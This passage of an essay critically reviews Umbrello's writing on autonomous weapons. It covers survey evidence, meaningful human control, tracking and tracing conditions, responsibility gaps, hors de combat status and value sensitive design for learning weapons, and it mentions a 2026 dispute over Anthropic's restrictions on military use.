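All respondents read a story about an armed drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq. A car approaches at speed with four people and what look like large weapons inside, and the driver is a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing all four and also five children who were playing near the road. A human operated the drone in one version of the story. It was autonomous in the other two, and in one of those it weighed the pros and cons of several options before attacking. Respondents then rated nine statements from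 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

Both the defence staff and the online civilians worried more about the autonomous drones than the human-operated one. The defence staff's average worry score was 53 for the human-operated drone and 67 and 72 for the two autonomous ones. The civilians' scores were 58, 66 and 70. The defence staff also rated the autonomous drones' actions as less respectful of human dignity (24 and 28, against 36) and trusted these drones less (30, against 41), whereas the civilians saw hardly any difference on either point. The defence staff blamed the human-operated drone itself slightly more than the autonomous ones, while the civilians blamed the autonomous drones more (about 50, against 29).

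So consulting soldiers might not produce a more permissive weapon, but the evidence for this is thin. Neither sample was representative, and Verdiesen and colleagues say that the two can't be compared directly. Boshuijzen-van Burken adds that a car speeding out from behind a mountain may remind someone who has served abroad of real danger, while most Dutch civilians would find it remote. The deaths of five children probably affected every score too. And a designer who knows that people feel uneasy about autonomous drones still can't tell whether to choose 2% or 0.5%.

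In a 2023 study more useful to designers, researchers in Australia gave 1,980 people, roughly representative of the population, a limited budget to spend on features for two autonomous machines. One was a submarine that destroyed mines by itself when it was 99% sure it had found one. About 61% of participants wanted it to ask a human for permission whenever it was less than 99% sure, 31% left it fully autonomous, and about 7% wanted it to ask every time. The other machine was a drone that dropped bombs. Only 28% paid for human-assisted decisions, compared with 40% for video recordings of the bombings and 39% for an emergency communication system.

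Participants could choose only about a quarter of the options, so the 28% figure doesn't mean that everyone else rejected human control. The exercise does show that ordinary people can make choices about thresholds and trade-offs, which is the kind of input Umbrello's empirical investigation lacks. But neither project included people living in a conflict area, who are the indirect stakeholders with the most to lose from a loose setting.

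### Secrecy, neutrality and marketing

Consultation is difficult when the weapon is secret. Boshuijzen-van Burken expects classified details to keep discussion with outsiders very abstract, and she suggests using hypothetical cases or consulting groups separately so that secrets don't pass between them. Military procurement is also slow, so the people who did the conceptual work may have changed jobs before engineers need a second round of it. Umbrello presents the method as easy to fit into existing engineering practice, but Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published account of anyone taking an autonomous system, military or civilian, through all three investigations. Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle to Umbrello's hope that rival states will coordinate their designs.

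Her more philosophical complaint is that *The Future of War* equates an ethical weapon with a law-abiding one. She thinks this treats the weapon as neutral until somebody programs the rules into it, which contradicts Umbrello and his co-authors' own view that no technology is neutral. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since someone can consistently believe that every weapon carries values and that the ethical ones carry lawful values. But her underlying point is right, because the number and type of sensors, the battery life and the tolerance for false alarms all affect who dies, and a designer could get these wrong in a weapon with impeccable legal rules in its code. She also thinks they underestimate how complex real targeting is, with many people checking a target before a pilot releases a bomb.

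Noto La Diega, a lawyer writing a year before the Delphi paper, opposes the whole approach. He calls artificial conscience, the attempt to build ethics into weapons, a "mere marketing ruse" to make the public accept them, and he wants a ban. Some of his arguments don't apply to Umbrello's proposal. He objects that designers would impose one culture's morality on everyone and would confuse law with ethics, but Umbrello proposes to program widely shared law and leave moral theories out. His argument about accountability is stronger. Legislators make law in public and answer for it, while a small group of programmers, often working for large companies, would choose a machine's values out of public view. The detector's setting is a good example of such a choice.

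The charge that the method is marketing is partly fair, since Umbrello openly hopes it will promote social acceptance. But that doesn't make it a ruse, since seat belts also helped make cars acceptable, and they saved lives. The important question is whether weapons designed this way would kill fewer civilians, and neither Umbrello nor Noto La Diega offers evidence about that.

### Why a manufacturer would bother

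Umbrello concedes that developers may see ethics as a handicap. In the case of the detector they could be right, because an army that chooses the stricter setting lets ten more combatants escape than an enemy with the looser one. Other values, such as reliability, are ones armies will pursue for their own reasons. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which found that commanders didn't trust autonomous functions to work as intended. Armies have much less reason to adopt restraint unless their enemies do the same, and the obvious way to arrange that is a binding agreement between states, the kind of measure Umbrello hoped to avoid needing.

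A 2026 dispute shows the risk a supplier can take by insisting on restraint. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had contract terms that barred its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company accept all lawful uses. It refused, and in March he designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that it probably would. A federal court in California had provisionally blocked a separate designation, made under another law, on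 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. Anthropic's terms limited what a customer could do with a general-purpose model and were not values built into a weapon. They also went beyond the law, whereas Umbrello would start from the law, so the case doesn't refute him. But it gives other suppliers a reason to hesitate before asking the Pentagon for more restraint than the law requires.

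## Umbrello's later papers on human control

In 2019 Umbrello asked which values designers should build into autonomous weapons, and by 2021 his main question was what it takes for people to control them. Somebody has to set a weapon's error threshold or its limit on civilian deaths, but that person may still have little control over what the weapon does next.

Campaigners and diplomats usually ask for "meaningful human control". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting this phrase at the centre of the debate. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks. Many governments like the idea, but Ekelhof (2019) complains in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that nobody knows what it means in practice.

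In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) looks for human control at what he calls the operational and design levels. The operational level is how armed forces plan and carry out attacks, and the design level is how engineers build the weapon. He says he isn't advocating the development of fully autonomous weapons, only examining whether people could control them.

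### How little a pilot decides

For the operational level, Umbrello uses Ekelhof's example of an ordinary air strike by a human pilot on a military compound. Before take-off the pilot receives a briefing with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. The expected civilian harm is low if the attackers take certain precautions. The forecast is for a cloudy night with heavy rain. The mission then has six steps:

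1. **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The navigation system already contains its location.
2. **Fix.** Onboard systems confirm the target. The pilot relies on them and on the planners' earlier checks, and usually doesn't look for the compound.
3. **Track.** The compound doesn't move, so the pilot has almost nothing to do.
4. **Target.** Legal and military experts have already checked the attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The pilot enters the data, and the weather rules out a new estimate of civilian harm.
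5. **Engage.** The computer suggests when to release the bombs and the pilot authorises it. The bombs then steer themselves by GPS.
6. **Assess.** The pilot can't see the damage through the cloud, so troops on the ground may have to check it.

Umbrello concludes that the pilot knows too little about the situation to have meaningful control. The planners made nearly all the important decisions. He therefore thinks that the military as an organisation controls the strike, and that the debate pays too much attention to the relationship between a weapon and its operator.

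He is right about the pilot, but the example doesn't show much about autonomous weapons. The planners chose this particular compound and would still have chosen it if a machine had flown the mission, so the machine wouldn't be an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross's sense. Planners can limit where, when and at what kind of object an autonomous weapon may fire, but that gives them less control than choosing the compound.

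Ekelhof herself concludes that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* raises a related doubt about whether the concept adds anything to the law. For example, proposed definitions often require attackers to have good information about the target, but the laws of war already require this. Much of the pilot's briefing is meant to meet such duties. If careful planning were enough for meaningful control, nearly every lawful strike would qualify. Umbrello answers that planning is necessary but not sufficient, and that the weapon's design matters too.

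### Tracking and tracing

Umbrello takes the design level from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold, roughly, that a person controls an action if it comes from the person's own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

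The first is *tracking*, which requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander orders an attack on an ammunition depot partly because nobody lives there. If a family has since moved in, a weapon that tracks the commander's reasons will abort the attack, while a GPS-guided bomb will hit the depot anyway.

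*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon can understand its capabilities and possible effects. This person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on doesn't meet this condition, even though he is "in the loop". Umbrello adds that a commander with a kill switch may not meet it either, because she may not understand why the weapon is behaving as it is.

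Tracking explains his surprising claim that more autonomy can sometimes mean more human control. A weapon that notices the family is more autonomous than the GPS-guided bomb, and it also does what the commander wanted more reliably. To say how far this goes, Umbrello uses five levels of autonomy from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
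2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Umbrello argues that even level 5 ("full") autonomy isn't a problem in itself. He reasons that military plans constrain every weapon, as they do every soldier, and that people have meaningful control over a weapon if it also satisfies tracking and tracing.

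This follows, but only because the two conditions are so demanding. A supporter of a ban could accept the argument and reply that nobody has built a level 5 weapon that meets both conditions. The tracking condition is especially hard to meet, since a weapon's sensors can't detect much of what matters for proportionality.

### When the weapon kills civilians

Umbrello tests his account on a case in which planners judge that up to three civilian deaths would be proportionate, and an autonomous weapon kills two civilians. He doesn't consider this a loss of control, because the civilians were inside the area that the planners had set and the deaths trace back to the briefing.

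This reasoning is hasty, because an estimate of civilian harm normally covers bystanders. If the weapon mistook the two civilians for soldiers and aimed at them, the total is still below three, but the attack also raises a question about distinction, as in Wood's example of the cleaner.

Suppose the weapon kills twenty. Umbrello calls this "technical recalcitrance", meaning that the weapon didn't behave as the people responsible for it intended. He would review its design and use to see whether its makers had made it as responsive as possible to those intentions. If they hadn't, he says, deploying it was unlawful, and he suggests this could be a criterion for a ban.

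The published article states that if the weapon was *not* designed to be responsive, "then the AWS was under MHC" (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems and MHC for meaningful human control), but the argument depends on the opposite claim. Umbrello's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), changes the wording to "cannot be said to be under MHC", so the original was evidently a slip.

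The case is harder if the designers did nothing wrong. Perhaps they tested the weapon thoroughly, the commander used it only in suitable conditions, and it made an error that the tests had predicted would happen once in every thousand attacks. In the thesis, Umbrello points out that a disproportionate strike doesn't prove that the weapon is defective, because it can also result from bad intelligence or a change in the situation. But if everyone acted reasonably, there may be nobody to blame for twenty deaths.

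### Can an organisation be responsible?

Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes serious harm but no person had enough control to be fairly held responsible. Umbrello thinks such gaps can arise when people consider military operations and weapon design separately. He treats the armed forces and their contractors as one large agent that can have meaningful control. He wants military planners to join design teams and engineers to share what they know with commanders.

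This would help with some kinds of responsibility. A state can compensate victims and withdraw a faulty weapon, and international law already holds states responsible for violations by their forces. But courts can't imprison an army, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They add that blaming people who lack these is unfair and may fail in court.

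A contractor might label the training images, an engineer set the error threshold, a lawyer approve the area and a commander launch the weapon. Together they might know everything relevant, but each would understand only a part. Tracing requires at least one person who understands enough, so knowledge spread across an organisation doesn't satisfy it. Umbrello mentions the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many people and says that identifying the groups involved will help to identify the individuals, but he doesn't explain how. One solution would be to name someone before each launch who has studied the test results and accepts responsibility. This would bring his view much closer to Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks.

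Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, gives reasons to doubt that even this person would have meaningful control. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she agrees with Umbrello that a weapon is part of a larger system of people and machines, but thinks the system also shapes how those people make decisions. She too draws on Fischer and Ravizza, and emphasises their requirement that the decision process be the person's own.

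One of her concerns is that machine learning is hard to understand. A neural network trained to distinguish wolves from dogs relied on the background, because the wolves were more often photographed on snow. She also cites evidence that people trust computers' suggestions too readily, especially under time pressure. Armies are adding to this pressure. The US Army wanted its ATLAS system for ground vehicles to help crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could manually.

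The wolf example is a problem for tracing. Umbrello suggests that designers may understand a weapon that its commander doesn't, but with machine learning the designers may not understand it either. Excessive trust in computers is less of a problem for him, because planners often have hours to check a suggestion, while an operator may have seconds. But if software also proposes the targets and estimates the civilian harm, a briefing could consist largely of suggestions that nobody has examined properly. Schwarz's evidence means that armies should test how often their staff catch the software's mistakes before they claim to have control, though it doesn't show that human control is impossible.

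### Ground weapons and changing situations

Umbrello recognises that planning may not provide enough control over ground weapons, because they will often face situations that planners didn't foresee. Better design might help, for example by making the weapon respond to an officer nearby. He concludes that states shouldn't ban autonomy as such but should consider banning specific types of weapon, with different treatment for air, ground and naval systems. He admits that developers could get around very specific definitions.

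Banning some types and allowing others is sensible, but whether a weapon flies is a poor guide to whether people can control it. A loitering munition flies, yet it may search a large area for targets that nobody has identified. A gun that guards a narrow strip of empty ground may encounter far fewer unexpected situations. How much the weapon has to decide after launch is a more useful criterion, and the Red Cross's proposed limits on targets, area and duration address it more directly.

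### Soldiers who can't fight back

Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, give another reason why planning before launch may not be enough. The protection for soldiers who are *hors de combat* extends to anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". They argue that this phrase covers more soldiers than people usually assume.

In their main example, from the First Gulf War, a tank brigade meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have rifles, but they can't damage the tanks or call for help, and the tank crews know this. Umbrello and Wood think that the Iraqis are *hors de combat*, although they are healthy and armed and haven't surrendered. The crews may drive on, disarm them or capture them, but may not simply kill them. If the tanks are escorting friendly infantry, however, the Iraqis are just as defenceless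 but no longer powerless, because they could kill some of those soldiers, and this makes them lawful targets.

The same reasoning applies to a fully autonomous Reaper drone on its way to attack an insurgent leader. If it passes over a company of heavily armed fighters who are isolated in the hills and can't harm it, it arguably isn't permitted to attack them. It is permitted to attack them if it is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground.

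This makes a fixed targeting rule hard to program, because the same drone should treat the same fighters differently on different missions. The right treatment can also change during a mission. While an army is capturing a city, enemy fighters there can still harm civilians and are usually lawful targets. Once the army controls a district, many more people in it are in the army's power, and control may shift from day to day. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single rule will work, even for one type of weapon, and that commanders must be able to change the targeting rules quickly.

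Their reading of the law is debatable. Armies may lawfully bomb a train carrying tanks to the front even if its crew can't fight back, and Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct response to this objection. The fighters in the hills might attack someone else tomorrow, which makes them a weaker example than the Iraqis. In an appendix, Umbrello and Wood accept that people in a position to harm others may be lawful targets.

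Their conclusion about programming doesn't depend on these cases, though, since recognising a wounded soldier also requires attention to the circumstances. That conclusion is a problem for the argument in *Coupling levels*, because if commanders need to update the rules during a mission, a plan made before take-off isn't enough. The Reaper shows that this applies to aircraft as well as ground weapons. The paper also weakens the 2019 case for technical superiority, because a weapon that no enemy can harm may have fewer people it can lawfully attack.

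### A design method for weapons that learn

In his thesis, Umbrello explains how engineers could design for human control. He uses a version of value sensitive design that he and Ibo van de Poel revised to deal with machine learning. People may not be able to tell what a system has learned, and the system may lose the values its designers built in as it keeps learning.

Their example is a neural network that helps a tax office decide which returns to investigate. To avoid discrimination, the designers stop it from using ethnicity. But postcodes can substitute for ethnicity, and even without postcodes the network may copy biases in the past decisions it learns from.

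Umbrello and van de Poel therefore extend the method to the system's whole life, so that developers monitor the system after release and redesign it when necessary. They also distinguish the values that designers should promote as far as possible from those that set limits on any acceptable design. They connect both kinds of value to engineering through seven existing principles for socially beneficial AI.

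Umbrello then applies this to autonomous aircraft. The values to promote come from the laws of war, including distinction and proportionality. The limits come from an EU expert group on AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (making systems understandable and someone accountable for them). He works out several design requirements that are meant to support distinction:

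| Value that limits the design | Principle | Examples of design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention of harm | Set requirements that tests can show to be unmet, and deploy in small steps | Validate the model, try to make it fail, and monitor it for changes during use |
| Explicability | Explain the system in a way its users can understand | Use tools that show what influenced a prediction |
| Respect for human autonomy | Let users ignore or change what the system does | Provide a manual override or kill switch, both on site and remotely |

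Developers would start with war games and small trials and gradually expand them, much as researchers do when testing new drugs. Umbrello thinks states should prohibit weapons that can't go through this process.

This is far more specific than the 2019 paper. Monitoring is particularly important for a weapon that keeps learning, because it may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests. But the requirements still set no limit on the number of errors. Relying on monitoring is also more dangerous in war than in a tax office, since the first sign of a fault may be that the weapon has killed someone.

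Umbrello is inconsistent about distinction, too. Early in the chapter he suggests that designers of autonomous aircraft may give it less priority because planners deal with it in the briefing, but he then builds all his examples around distinction. He leaves proportionality mainly to the planners, which is more realistic than expecting the weapon to judge it. He also wants the design process to consider manufacturers' economic interests, but doesn't explain how designers would consult people who live in war zones.

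Umbrello's book *Designed for Death* (2022), with a foreword by Galliott, closely follows the approach of the thesis. Umbrello looks for a middle way between banning all autonomous weapons and accepting them all, and uses value sensitive design to ask which types could be acceptable.

### What changed after 2019

Umbrello still opposes a blanket ban and still wants engineers to start from the laws of war. But in the thesis, he accepts that Wood's arguments in a 2020 article are strong enough to "neutralise" his own earlier case for preferring lethal autonomous weapons. Wood argued that if autonomous weapons become as fast and precise as their supporters expect, they should also be able to defeat enemies without killing them, which would make lethal force unnecessary. Autonomous weapons that disable people or destroy equipment could still have some of the benefits Umbrello described in 2019.

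He has also become more willing to support prohibiting weapons. The Delphi paper set aside whether the technology would work. In the thesis, he says states should prohibit autonomous weapons until the weapons can understand their surroundings well enough to respect *hors de combat* status, and that his approach excludes human-like fighting machines. He thus returns to the selective bans he supported in *The Future of War*. *Coupling levels* doesn't repeat his warning that a ban would drive research underground. It calls for cooperation between armies and their suppliers, whereas in the Delphi paper he had hoped for common design principles among states.

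Umbrello now says he is "partial" to the objection from human dignity, which he didn't answer in 2019, but he thinks dignity is too hard to define for a binding treaty. That may be a good reason to keep the word out of a treaty, but not to reject the rule that the objection supports. The Red Cross proposal would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, and states could adopt it without agreeing on what dignity means.
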